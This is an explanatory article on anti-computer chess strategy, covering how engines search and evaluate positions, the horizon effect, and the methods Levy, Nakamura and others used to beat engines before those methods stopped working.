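# Anti-computer play in chess and why it stopped working

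## How chess engines choose moves and what it means to exploit one

Anti-computer play means choosing chess moves because a program will handle the resulting positions badly, even if other moves are objectively better. Strong players developed it in the 1970s, and a few still won games with it in the late 2000s. They avoided open positions full of captures, where fast calculation decides the game, and aimed for locked pawns and slow plans. David Levy, a Scottish international master (the title below grandmaster), was one of the first to do this in public. In 1968 he bet several artificial intelligence researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. According to the magazine Creative Computing (1977), when Levy played several programs at once one evening, he took them "out of book" (away from their stored opening moves) as soon as he could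 and then played "somewhat closed positional games".

Humans won such games while examining far fewer positions than the machines. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts a human player at about two positions a second and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 200 million. Levy's strongest computer opponents examined about 3,000 a second, some 1,500 times his own rate, and he beat them with quiet moves. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, a leading program of the day, from a blocked position in which Rybka had more material. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) uses that game to show what computers were bad at.

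### Search and evaluation

A chess engine is a program that picks moves by searching ahead and evaluating the positions it reaches. In a search of three ply, where a ply is one move by one side, the engine generates each of its legal moves, every reply, and every answer to those replies. It then scores each final position, usually in pawns, so that +1 means roughly "as good as an extra pawn". Working backwards from these scores, it keeps the highest wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is to move, then plays the move with the best resulting score. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

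A search's result can only be as good as the scores given to the positions where it stops. In the classical design, a programmer writes the scoring rules by hand. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, describes the usual method: count the pieces, then add smaller terms for mobility, control of squares, pawn formation and king safety, with the piece count dominating everything else. Some chess knowledge is hard to write as rules. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder and once asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad positional move so that he could fix the program. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

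Plain minimax also requires far too much computation. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching six ply means examining 35 to the sixth power, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning removes most of that work without changing the answer. In Marsland's example, the engine is considering a move and has already found one reply that holds it to a score of 5. It then looks at a second reply and immediately finds an answer worth 6. A sensible opponent will not choose the second reply, because the first is better for the opponent, so the engine can skip its remaining answers to the second. The saving depends on looking at good moves early, so engines order moves carefully. They search to one ply, then two, then three, using each pass to order the moves in the next (iterative deepening), and they keep a table of positions already searched.

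A search that stops at a fixed depth can also stop in the middle of an exchange. If the last move is a queen taking a defended pawn, a simple count of material includes the extra pawn but not the recapture. Engines deal with this by using quiescence search, which keeps trying captures from each final position until none are left, and only then evaluates.

Programmers have gone back and forth on whether an engine should look at every move. The Northwestern University program Chess, which dominated computer tournaments in the 1970s, at first searched only a handful of moves picked by a "plausible-move generator". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, David Slate and Larry Atkin replaced this in 1973 with a full-width search of every move, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The change worked, and Marsland considered the 1980 world computer championship, where the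 fast machine Belle decisively beat the selective program Chaos in a playoff, perhaps the best evidence to that date that deeper search more than made up for missing knowledge.

Engines later became selective again in a safer way, by testing a move with a quick search before dropping it. The best-known test is null-move pruning, which *The horizon problem*, from the University of Vermont, explains. The engine skips its turn in the search and searches the resulting position less deeply. If its position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and abandons the branch. This assumption fails when any move does harm and passing would be best, which happens mostly in endgames.

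Engines can use two stored sources in addition to search. An opening book contains the first moves of known openings, which the engine plays without calculating. Endgame tablebases contain the exact result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, currently seven including the kings. In positions that neither source covers, the engine relies on search alone.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source engine on the pattern of DeepMind's AlphaZero, works differently. A large neural network takes a position and returns a policy, meaning a probability for each legal move, and a value, meaning an expected result. Nobody writes these judgements by hand. The network learns them mainly from games the engine plays against itself. The search then grows a tree one position at a time, and at each step it follows the move with the highest total of

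Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the move's probability under the policy, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to that move, and c is a constant. The engine tries moves with a high P early. As n grows, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has visited most. The search can go deep into a likely line while barely examining a neighbouring one. If the policy gives a strong reply a tiny probability, the search may take a long time to visit it at all.

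Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, combines the two designs by keeping the deep alpha-beta search and using a small neural network for the evaluation. It runs on a home computer, and Klein judged it the strongest engine available in 2022, ahead of Leela.

### The horizon effect

A chess engine does not account for what happens after the last position it searches. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the name still used for the resulting errors, the horizon effect. Hans Berliner was a former world correspondence chess champion who had turned to computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives a fuller account, and its best-known example involves a trapped bishop.

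*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation, which names each square with a letter and a number. White's bishop on a4 is doomed. Black's pawns attack it, and if it retreats to b3, the pawn move c5–c4 traps it. Suppose a program searches three ply and then runs a quiescence search that considers only captures. It finds that the retreat loses the bishop, so it chooses the pawn move e4–e5, which attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats to b3, and the three ply are used up. Black can still play c5–c4, but that move is not a capture, so the quiescence search skips it and the program scores the bishop as safe. White has lost a pawn without saving the bishop. On the next move the program faces the same threat and gives up a rook for a bishop to push the loss out of range again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves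 in a row and turn a large advantage into a hopeless position.

He called this the negative horizon effect, because the program is putting off a loss. In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a gain too early. In one of his positions, White can open a file for the rooks at any time, and Black can't prevent it. The right plan is to bring a rook to the file first, and a person knows there is no hurry. A three-ply program opens the file at once, because that is the only way to get "control of an open file" within three ply, and Black's rook contests the file a move later.

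A third position has almost no tactics. White is a pawn up in a king and pawn endgame and wins by walking the king around the side of the board to attack Black's pawns from behind. Berliner predicted that the programs of the day would put the king on the most central square, because their evaluation gave that a higher score, and then shuffle it back and forth when no other move scored higher. He wrote that even a poor human player would know that this leads nowhere.

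Programmers partly addressed the problem by extending the search two ply along the main line and by extending it after checks. But a longer search only moves the horizon, as Berliner pointed out, and a one-move extension misses a threat that takes two moves to carry out. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Marsland still calling the horizon effect "an unresolved defect of chess programs" in 1992.

Berliner was wrong, however, to argue in 1973 that programs built on this model could never be extended to master strength. Belle, a program of exactly this kind running on faster hardware, earned a United States master rating in 1983. The horizon effect was real, but in most games it did not matter enough to keep a fast machine below master level.

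Levy encountered a program's search horizon in 1979, in a televised game against Chess 4.8, the successor to the version he had beaten the year before. *Computer chess history* (Friedel, 2017) reproduces the game with the machine's log. The program had Black and was winning. It had to detect a threat to its queen at its 26th or 27th move, but its search then reached only as far as its 29th. White's move immediately after that, a rook to c3 without check or capture, won Black's queen for a rook. The game ended in a draw.

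### How far ahead a machine can look

The depth an engine can reach follows from the number of positions it can examine. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that with W legal moves per position, and with the best move examined first every time, an alpha-beta search to D ply must look at

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. Each extra ply therefore multiplies the work by about the square root of W on average. With 35 moves that is 5.9, and since 2 to the power 2.56 is 5.9, a doubling of speed buys 1/2.56 of a ply, or about 0.4.

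Creative Computing reported that the programs usually took three minutes per move. In Friedel's log, Chess 4.8 examined 713,868 positions in 245 seconds, about 2,900 a second, on one of the most powerful computers of the time. Schaeffer provides the figure for Deep Blue. A slow twelve-move attacking plan, in which a player locks the centre, brings the pieces round behind the pawns and then breaks through, takes 24 ply, counting both players' moves.

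| Machine | Positions in three minutes | Full ply completed | Time needed for 24 full ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.8 (1979) | 520,000 | 6 | 73 million years |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 36 billion | 12 | 1,070 years |

These numbers are rough because real engines do not always try the best move first, and quiescence search takes up some of the search time while stored results save some. But the formula is close. For three minutes at Belle's speed of about 100,000 positions a second, it gives eight ply, which is about what Belle reached. Closed positions have fewer legal moves, and with 25 moves instead of 35, Deep Blue completes 14 ply, which is still ten too few.

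Deep Blue was nearly 70,000 times as fast as Chess 4.8, and the extra speed let it search six ply deeper. Berliner thought that a master had to be able to look 14 or more ply ahead at least once a game, but a master does that along only one or two forcing lines. A full-width search would need 27 or 28 doublings of Deep Blue's speed to reach the end of the twelve-move plan in three minutes. Without that speed, the engine has to tell the good plan from aimless shuffling by evaluating positions halfway through it, before the plan has achieved anything. Klein says that humans were for a long time better than engines at evaluating positions and worse at searching, and he gives very closed positions as the typical case. Opponents of the early programs were choosing positions where search helped least.

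Selective search can look much further ahead with the same number of positions. The search tree of Berliner's experimental program grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 3 per ply, because the program looked at very few moves. If an engine could hold the factor to 2, Deep Blue's 36 billion positions would cover 35 ply, and doubling the speed would add another. But the engine may discard the move that mattered, and a quiet move with a distant purpose is an obvious candidate.

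### Three things that people call a weakness

The simplest kind of error is misjudgement, where the engine's score for a position differs from the true result with best play. Misjudgement doesn't always hurt the engine's result. In the last phase of Levy's 1979 game, Chess 4.8 had a king and one pawn against a king and queen, and it scored itself nine pawns behind. Chess theory had known for more than a century that the position was a draw. The program didn't have this theory, but it used brute-force search to find a way to keep its pawn at each turn, and Levy could make no progress. Modern engines give the same kind of wrong score to fortresses, which are positions that the weaker side can hold forever.

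Practical exploitation means that a person wins more points from an engine by aiming at its misjudgements than they would by simply playing well. Friedel describes a trick from 1983 against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer. White has a king and bishop against a knight and several pawns. Black's knight is stuck in the corner, but capturing it loses, because Black's king then escorts the pawns to promotion. White instead leaves the knight alone and plays a king move that looks pointless. On one of its lower levels, the computer finds the winning king move, calculates that the move loses the knight, and gives away a pawn to push that loss beyond its search horizon. It does so again a few moves later, and White draws. Friedel says none of this would work against a human. UC Irvine's teaching notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) mention the horizon effect as something that "used to be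 an easy way to win games against computers".

Exploitability leaves the human out of it. The term comes from game theory, and it measures how much a player loses to the best possible opponent of that particular player, someone with unlimited computing power who knows exactly how the player will behave. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and write S(p, q) for the average score per game of player p against opponent q when each has White half the time. Then

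E(p) = v − min S(p, q)

where the minimum runs over all possible opponents q, and v is what a perfect player would average against another perfect player. Because the colours alternate, v is ½.

Suppose that chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, and that the engine is deterministic, so it always plays the same move in the same situation. When it plays Black, either some fixed sequence of white moves beats it or none does. If one exists, White can repeat it in every game, and the engine always scores 0 as Black. If none exists, an ideal opponent will always draw. The engine therefore gives up either half a point or nothing per game as Black, and the same holds when it plays White. Averaged over the two colours, its exploitability must be zero, a quarter or half a point per game. The same three values are possible if chess is a forced win for White.

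Exploitability therefore distinguishes poorly between deterministic engines. A beginner who always answers the same way has an exploitability of half a point. So does an engine that beats every living grandmaster but has one undiscovered sixty-move losing line with each colour. Finding a winning line against an engine proves that its exploitability is at least a quarter of a point, but failing to find one proves very little, because the search is as large as the game.

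Real engines are often not quite deterministic. Parallel processors finish in varying order, time limits stop the search at different points, and the opening book may choose among moves at random. This randomness means exploitability can take any value from zero to half a point. If a book leads Black into a lost line in one game out of five and the engine draws all its other games, it gives up a tenth of a point per game as Black and a twentieth overall. To exploit this, a human who knows the line still has to play the engine often enough, remember the line, and play it without a mistake.

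## How people played to beat computers

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy explains how he approached his 1978 match with Chess 4.7, the Northwestern University program. Before each move, he checked that the program had no short sequence, of "three or five, or maybe even seven moves", that would win material or harm him in some other way. He seems to have counted each side's moves separately, since the numbers are all odd, which would make this a search of about seven ply. Once a move had passed this test, he could choose it for reasons that would matter only further ahead than the program could search. He did not need to know in advance which moves the program would play.

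This method exploited weaknesses in the engine's search, while others exploited its piece values, its stored openings, or its tendency to give the same reply every time.

### Waiting for the program to drift

A chess player cannot pass, so a program has to move even when nothing is under attack. Its search then returns almost the same score for each of its thirty or so legal moves, and small evaluation terms decide which one it plays. For example, the program moves a rook because the new square gives it a little more mobility, then moves it again a few turns later because of another small term. Levy relied on such moves. He says the program would occasionally weaken its position slightly, or move a piece away from an area that he meant to enter later.

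Levy called his approach the "do-nothing" strategy. He developed it further with Danny Kopec, another international master, before his 1984 match with Cray Blitz, then the world champion among programs. They also played many fast games to sharpen Levy's tactics, because he had retired from tournament chess and one slip could lose a game he had played well for forty moves. Donald Michie, an AI researcher who had taken part of the 1968 bet against Levy, later described the method in a paper quoted by the grandmaster Raymond Keene in *Computer slayer* (1989). Michie gives Levy's slogan as "do nothing — but do it very well". By Michie's account, Levy headed for blocked positions with no tactics, and sooner or later the machine drifted into a strategically lost position without being able to recognise it.

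Levy nearly lost the first game of his 1978 match against Chess 4.7 by overdoing this. Playing White, he had no piece or pawn beyond his third rank after nine moves, while Chess 4.7 had two pawns in the centre and most of its pieces out. On move 12 the program gave up a knight for a pawn on e3, and by move 18 it had a rook and two pawns for a bishop and a knight, with White's king exposed. Levy drew after 64 moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the moves of all five games.

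Michie also noted that the style did not work against human masters, and that a player stronger than Levy but less experienced with computers might get impatient, try some tactics before the machine had gone wrong, and lose.

A game played by Dominic Lawson suggests that the method could be taught. Lawson, a former county player whose rating Michie put at about 2250, had roughly an hour's briefing from Levy and then played a 30-minute game against Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen about a month earlier. According to Michie, Lawson's do-nothing play put the machine in "extreme jeopardy" before he ran short of time and lost. The evidence is thin, because this was one informal game and Michie was promoting Levy's own match with Deep Thought.

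Levy played Deep Thought at the end of 1989 and lost every game, though he had a very good position in the first. Michie gives the speed of the top machines as over 700,000 positions a second. By the formula in the previous section, a machine that fast completes ten ply in three minutes, compared with six for Levy's opponents of the late 1970s, so a seven-ply safety check was no longer enough. "The program could just see too much", Levy told the Computer History Museum.

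### Levy against Chess 4.7, third game

Levy remembers one game of the 1978 match in particular, in which he opened with the English Opening (1.c4) and played it like a Sicilian Defence with the colours reversed. The Sicilian was his favourite defence as Black, so he knew which endgames to aim for, and as White he had an extra move. The third game, which began 1.c4 Nf6 2.a3 Nc6 3.Nc3 d5, fits this description best. Levy exchanged his c-pawn for Black's d-pawn, as Black usually does in the Sicilian. Black's knight recaptured on d5 and then took Levy's knight on c3, and Levy took back with his b-pawn. This cleared his own pawn from the b-file, so his rooks could use it. When his queen came to a4, the program drove it away with 12...b5, which gained time but put a pawn on the file where Levy's rooks were about to stand.

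14.Rfb1 Rad8 15.Qb2 Rb8 16.Be3 Qd6

Black's rook has used two moves to go from a8 to b8, the square next door. Black's queen is back on the square it left five moves earlier. Levy exchanged a pair of bishops and then, on move 19, the queens. Each side now had two rooks, a bishop, a knight and seven pawns, and there was very little to calculate. Levy put both rooks on the b-file, exchanged the other bishops, moved his knight out of the rooks' way and attacked the b5 pawn:

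28.a4 Na7 29.Ne4 bxa4 30.Rb6 d5 31.Nc5 Nb5 32.Nxa4 Ra8

The rook that reached b6 on move 30 had come to the b-file on move 14, 32 ply earlier, when the program was searching about six ply ahead. Material was still level. Black's queen's rook had now made four moves (to d8, b8, d8 and a8) and was back in its starting corner.

33.c4 dxc4 34.dxc4 Nd4

The exchange on c4 gave White a passed pawn, meaning one that no enemy pawn can stop. Levy attacked the knight once and then ran with the pawn:

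35.e3 Nf3 36.c5 Ng5 37.c6 Ne4 38.c7 Rxf2+

Black's knight took four moves to reach e4, where it supported an attack on the f2 pawn. By the time the program won that pawn, White's c-pawn was one square from becoming a queen. The game ended four moves later with a rook check on b8 that forced the pawn through.

The horizon effect probably explains the knight's journey. When the knight went to f3 on move 35, White's pawn needed four more moves to promote, so the new queen would appear at the eighth ply of the search. A six-ply search would end with the pawn on c7. This explanation isn't certain, because the program may have searched deeper than six plies with so few pieces on the board.

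The Sicilian was not in itself a safe choice against a computer. Keene's column also gives a 1988 speed game in which Ildikó Mádl, a member of Hungary's Olympic gold medal team, played it with Black against the Novag Super Expert, a commercial chess computer. She chose one of its sharpest lines and left her king in the centre, and the computer won a pawn and exposed the king with a tactical sequence. Keene thought the Sicilian was misguided against a machine and recommended the more strategic Caro-Kann. Levy avoided this danger in the same opening family because he exchanged queens.

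### Locked pawns and useless rooks

Levy's third game was quiet, but its pawns were never fully locked. When an opponent's pawn advanced, players who wanted to block the position completely pushed past it instead of capturing, until the pawns stood head to head. The only way to make progress then is a pawn break, a pawn move that attacks an enemy pawn and so opens a line. Rooks and queens need open lines. Without them an extra rook does nothing, but the piece count in a classical evaluation still gives it almost its full value.

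In *More on computers and humans* (2008), the chess writer Dana Mackenzie describes reaching a blocked position by accident. In 2004 he was playing Black against Fritz 7, set to a reduced strength of 2400, and had blundered away two exchanges (an exchange is a rook for a bishop or knight). He thought a human opponent would have won by advancing the queenside pawns and opening a file for the rooks. Fritz delayed and gave up a bishop for a knight, which left Black's other knight with a strong square on d5. It then advanced its a-pawn too early, which let Mackenzie block it with his own pawn, and by move 45 nothing could get through.

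The rules allow a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Fritz shuffled its pieces for 49 moves and then moved a pawn, which restarted the count. It shuffled for 48 more and moved another pawn. The game ended in a draw on move 192. Mackenzie later gave a position from this game to Fritz 9, a newer version at full strength, which still scored White 2.6 pawns ahead after fifteen minutes.

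He first wrote that any human could see in fifteen seconds that White had no way through. In a postscript he was less sure. White could try giving up a rook to break the blockade on b4, and he needed some analysis to find what he thought was a defence. The position is probably a draw and Fritz's score is probably wrong, but his analysis doesn't prove it.

A grandmaster match from the same year shows the difference closing the position made. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* describes two games in which Rybka started a pawn down against Vadim Milov. In the first, Milov gave the pawn back to drive Rybka's king into the open, got at most a slightly better position, and drew by perpetual check. The second game closed early and was "a disaster for Rybka". Milov's extra pawn gave him an advantage he could use to win once the position was closed.

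A player who is behind in material has a harder time, because a blockade by itself only draws. To win, the player must eventually open the position, which lets the engine use its extra pieces. The blockade also depends on the engine pushing its pawns past the opponent's. Copeland concludes from Nakamura's game, described next, that space is easy to overvalue and that pawn breaks are what matter in closed positions.

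### Offering material

If an engine overvalues pieces that have nothing to do, an opponent can exploit this by giving up material that the engine won't be able to use. The grandmaster László Hazai did this to a human, Arshak Petrosian, when he offered his queen to close the position completely. In *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, the national master Sam Copeland writes that Petrosian has received some criticism for accepting it so quickly, and that engines would take the queen too.

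Andy Hortillosa, a reader of Mackenzie's post, reported a sharper version against Fritz 9. When he played the Grand Prix Attack, an aggressive line against the Sicilian, the program kept capturing on c2 and then taking the rook on a1 while he built up a mating attack on the other side of the board. In his case the program did win material, but it misjudged how much time it had to stop the attack.

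The risk of a sacrifice depends on its purpose. A player who gives up a rook for a knight to keep the position closed needs it to stay closed, while a player who gives up a piece for an attack has to calculate correctly against an opponent that defends by calculating. In his 2002 match with Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik won the second and third games with quiet, long-term play, according to *Why can't humans beat computers in chess?*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess. In the sixth game he had the better position and sacrificed a piece for an attack, but Fritz found a complete defence.

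Programmers could also change the values a program assigned to material. The version of Rybka that played Milov assigned a lower value to the exchange than the standard version did, although according to ChessBase this probably affected only the games in which Rybka started an exchange down.

### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

Hikaru Nakamura combined a locked position with offers of material against Rybka on the Internet Chess Club in 2008. Each side had three minutes for the whole game. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*.

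Rybka, playing White, opened with the Grob (1.g4), which Copeland considers a bad opening. Nakamura gave Rybka room to advance its pawns rather than trying to punish the opening, and Rybka kept advancing them until the position was hopelessly blocked. Extra space usually raises an engine's evaluation, so each advance could improve Rybka's score while removing one of the remaining ways to open the board.

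Nakamura then gave up both of his rooks for minor pieces. This put Rybka about four pawns ahead by the usual piece values, but Rybka had no way to break through.

Rybka could have drawn by shuffling its pieces for fifty moves. But an engine normally scores a draw as zero and a position in which it counts itself four pawns ahead as about +4. If it gives up a pawn to restart the fifty-move count, the score falls to about +3, still far better than zero. A contempt setting lowers the score of a draw further, and the Rybka that played Milov later that year had one. Fritz 7 faced the same choice against Mackenzie, but it had harmless pawn moves available, so its game ended in a draw. Rybka could avoid the draw only with a pawn break that gave up a pawn.

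Copeland calls the break a serious error, but Rybka had not yet lost. It still had a fortress available but missed it because it was very short of time. Nakamura then broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave mate on move 271.

The clock mattered a great deal because 271 moves in three minutes leaves an average of two thirds of a second per move. The engine has little time to search, and the human has to move almost without thinking. In March 2008, one of Mackenzie's readers described what was probably the same game, writing that Nakamura had just mated the club's TransWarp computer account with five bishops and less than three seconds left.

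Copeland, who watched many of these games live, remembers that masters using this method mostly scraped draws, though he admits that his memory is a little shaky. Mackenzie's readers put the computer account's rating at about 3600 and Nakamura's at about 3300. A player rated 300 points below an opponent is expected to score about 15 per cent, so a draw was more than three times the expected result and raised the lower-rated player's rating. Another reader insisted that Nakamura didn't play for rating points and wanted practice in locking positions.

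### A slow attack on the king

Locked pawns can also hide an attack, as they often do when Black plays the King's Indian Defence, a standard opening. White's pawns stand on c4, d5 and e4 and Black's on d6 and e5, so neither side can open the centre quickly. Black moves a knight away from f6, advances the f-pawn to f5 and then f4, and plays the g-pawn to g5. The knights go to g6 and f6, the h-pawn to h5 and a rook to f7. The bishop retreats to f8, and the rook moves to g7. Then the g-pawn advances to g4 and attacks White's pawn on f3. Black has now made eleven moves, and the first capture comes on the twelfth, so the plan is about as long as the one in the previous section that lay far beyond Deep Blue's full-width search.

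The evaluation doesn't help much either, because it scores several of the moves as bad. The bishop has gone back to its starting square, and the rook on g7 stands behind its own pawn with hardly any moves. A king-safety term that counts enemy pieces bearing on the king's position will stay low until the lines open. An engine with White may therefore spend those eleven moves on something else.

The attack must eventually open lines, and short-range calculation then decides the game. White also gets eleven moves and in this structure usually uses them to attack on the other wing. An engine can find good moves there without accounting for Black's plan. Timing the break is difficult even for a world-class player. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* describes a game in which the grandmaster Rustam Kasimdzhanov needed to open the position to win against a computer and seems to have done so too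 early. He ran short of time and settled for a draw, which the computer allowed even though it was ahead on the clock.

### Leaving the opening book

An opening book's stored moves take an engine to the middlegame in a sound position that it could not always have found by itself. A player can remove this advantage by making an unusual early move. Levy played 2.a3 in the third and fifth games of his 1978 match, a harmless move that few stored lines would have covered so early.

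*24 February 1993*, a TalkChess forum post by JBNielsen, describes a rapid game that IBM's Deep Blue team played against Bjarke Kristensen during a visit to Denmark. The machine's first move after its opening book ended was 9.Nb5, which the post marks as a blunder, and it lost. Kristensen had not played anything strange. The book had ended in a position where several pieces were already in contact.

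Odd moves also have a drawback, because they usually do little and give the opponent a free turn or a share of the centre. Kasparov opened one game against Deep Blue in 1997 with 1.d3, hoping the machine would handle the opening badly without stored moves. Similar openings in other games of the match backfired. With Black he judged the passive approach too dangerous and came to prefer a known opening, even one in the machine's book, especially a closed one in which the machine would have difficulty finding a plan.

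### Rehearsing against a predictable program

Opponents can practise against an engine that gives the same reply in the same situation. According to Copeland, the masters on the Internet Chess Club worked by trial and error, and the engine repeated its strategic mistakes from game to game because it could not learn from them. A small example is Hortillosa's rook on a1, which he could count on Fritz 9 to take.

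M ANSARI (2008), in *Rybka (without Nb1) vs FM Meyer (ELO 2280) 0-3 (PGN)!*, made the same point about games in which Rybka started without a knight, which he had also won. He wrote that Rybka would repeat moves, so it was "quite predictable once you know the 'trick'". He also thought the handicap was too big, so the trick mattered less in these games than it sounds.

This method needs many games against an unchanged opponent. Players could get these online, where a computer account might accept game after game, but a formal match lasts perhaps six or eight games, and the programmers may change the engine or its opening book between games. An engine that is not fully deterministic can also depart from the rehearsed line at any point.

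### Playing against one's own style

Levy won his international master title in 1969 with what he calls a "fairly risky sharp style", creating complicated positions that frightened his human opponents. Some of them played badly, and others were glad to take a draw. Keene points out that a program cannot be frightened, using Mádl's game as an example. She threatened mate with a move that "might unnerve a human opponent", and the program replied strongly.

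After scoring two and a half points in the first three games of his 1978 match, Levy decided to find out what would happen if he played sharply. In the fourth game he answered 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 with 2...f5, an opening he calls unsound. He remembers a very sharp position in which the program "just killed me", but the players traded queens on move 8, with Levy a pawn down, and the program took until move 55 to win. He went back to his long-term strategy for the fifth game and won the match.

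Kasparov had less success with the change of style. He wrote that the drawback in all the 1997 match games was that the approach wasn't his, and that while playing anti-computer chess he was also playing "anti-Kasparov chess". Levy had partly avoided this problem. His reversed Sicilian gave him slow positions that a program handled badly, and he had been playing for the resulting endgames, from the other side of the board, for most of his life.

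## Three views of why those methods stopped working

By about 2010, hardly anyone was still beating the leading engines by locking the pawns and waiting. The strength view is that engines became so good overall that their remaining errors no longer decided games. The design view is that programmers, and later learning methods, repaired the faults that players like Levy and Nakamura had exploited. The hidden-fault view is that engines still have serious faults, but people can no longer steer games into positions that expose them.

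Nobody seems to have argued for any of these three views in quite this form to explain why anti-computer play stopped working. The versions below are reconstructed from arguments made for other purposes, such as forecasting ratings, explaining engine scores to club players, and attacking Go programs.

### The strength view

*Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, compares two opposite forecasts that groups of chess-machine builders published in 1990. Berliner's group had run long series of games between versions of its own program and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not "in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which had built Deep Thought, predicted a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 ply in full and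 more than 30 along selected lines. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

Hsu's view depends on the premise that errors become rarer and smaller as the search gets deeper. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engines Rybka and Komodo, gives a recent example in *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You* (2024). In a 2023 game, Black had to choose between moving his king to h7 or h8. The engine Torch at first rated the moves about equal. It needed a depth of 34 or more, but no added knowledge about king moves, to find that one gave Black a clear advantage and the other was a mistake.

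Better pruning can have the same effect as faster hardware. Regan describes late move reductions, in which the engine searches its most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. This can cut the factor by which the search grows with each ply from about 6 to under 2, enough for a machine of Deep Blue's speed to look past the end of a slow twelve-move attack. But the method delays the discovery of good moves that look poor at first. If an engine searches such moves to half depth, it may not find that a 24-ply plan starting with one works until its nominal depth reaches 48.

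The strength view also depends on players being able to make small errors without losing. Kaufman puts the dividing line between a drawn and a won position at an advantage of about 0.7 of a pawn. The main engines now use a scale that marks this line as +1.00, the point from which White should win half the games. After the best defences to 1.d4, White stands below +0.20. Even if Black could skip a turn after 1.e4, White would stand at about +0.90, which Kaufman calls dangerously close to losing for Black but is still short of the line.

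Suppose an engine loses 0.02 of a pawn per move on average. Over 60 moves it loses 1.2 pawns, enough for a perfect opponent to win. If a faster machine halves the average error, the total is 0.6 and the game is a draw, even though the engine still errs on every move. Human opponents also make errors, so the engine needs less accuracy to avoid losing to them. Real errors are not spread evenly, and a single large one can lose the game, so this example shows only how a modest gain in accuracy could end human wins fairly abruptly.

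Defenders of the strength view can add that chess rewards calculation more than most board games do. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, argued that whether a game favours people or machines depends on how far ahead its tactical sequences run, how much tactics contribute to long-term strategy, and how many reasonable moves a typical position offers. He thought all three favoured machines in chess. Its tactics are often short "firecracker strings" that dazzle humans but are trivial for computers. A player with a good slow plan still has to get through those tactics to carry it out, as Levy found against Deep Thought.

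On this view, people stop winning once an engine's errors stay within the drawing margin. As the gap in strength widens further, people's own errors exceed that margin, and they stop drawing too.

Regan used the frequency of draws to derive a limit on ratings. If a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine and loses the rest, the human scores 1 per cent, and the Elo formula puts the engine about 800 points higher, at 3600. Such a player could draw only one game in 500 against an engine rated 4000.

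The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how often a human could draw today. TechSpot puts Stockfish at about 3653, and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, peaked at 2882. That gap implies an expected score of 1.2 per cent, or one draw in about 43 games if Carlsen never won. Copeland reports a similar consensus, that the very best humans might get a few draws with White. Kaufman's estimate is far lower. Damas Clásicas (2025) suggested in the TalkChess thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that nobody could draw a single full-board game against a Leela network specially trained to beat humans. Kaufman replied that an existing network, trained to play without one of its knights, would already win every normal game against any human, though over "many thousands of games" "it might give up a draw".

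If "many thousands" means 5,000, the gap is 1,600 points and the engine's rating against Carlsen would be near 4500. The two estimates can't both be right on a single scale. The Stockfish figure may have little bearing on games against humans because, as Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. Kaufman's estimate is an expert's guess that isn't based on thousands of games.

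Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, takes the drawing argument furthest. "Chess is essentially a draw", he writes, and a program that calculates deeply enough can steer any position to at least a draw. He thinks this happens at around Elo 4000. As stated, the claim is too strong, because no player can force a draw from a lost position, so the argument holds only if the engine never enters one. Friedel gives no calculation for the 4000 figure, and one of his readers had arrived at 3700 to 3800 by extrapolating from the growing share of draws in computer games.

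A similar forecast has failed before. According to rebel13.nl, the website of the engine Rebel, some people said in the 1990s that all games would be drawn once top engines searched 14 ply. Engines passed that depth and kept beating each other, although it is now common for 80 to 90 per cent of games between the very best to be drawn. The drawing margin is wide, but an engine can still make an error large enough to lose.

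### The design view

Faster hardware does almost nothing to fix some errors. Fritz 7 would have had to look nearly 300 ply ahead to see by search alone that its blocked game against Mackenzie would end in a draw. An engine that gives a shut-in rook its full value will still do so on a machine a thousand times as fast. Berliner's group made this point in a 1990 forecast, writing that once a "knowledge gap" had opened, small increases in search depth could not close it.

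The other premise is that people did close it, by changing the programs. Rybka became much stronger when it went from version 2.3.1 to version 3 in 2008, and Regan gives part of the credit to Kaufman, who adjusted the evaluation by testing it in large numbers of games. Other programmers also drew on strong players' judgement. *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin*, a Chess.com report, says the Deep Blue team credited the grandmaster Joel Benjamin with teaching the machine how a human thinks about chess.

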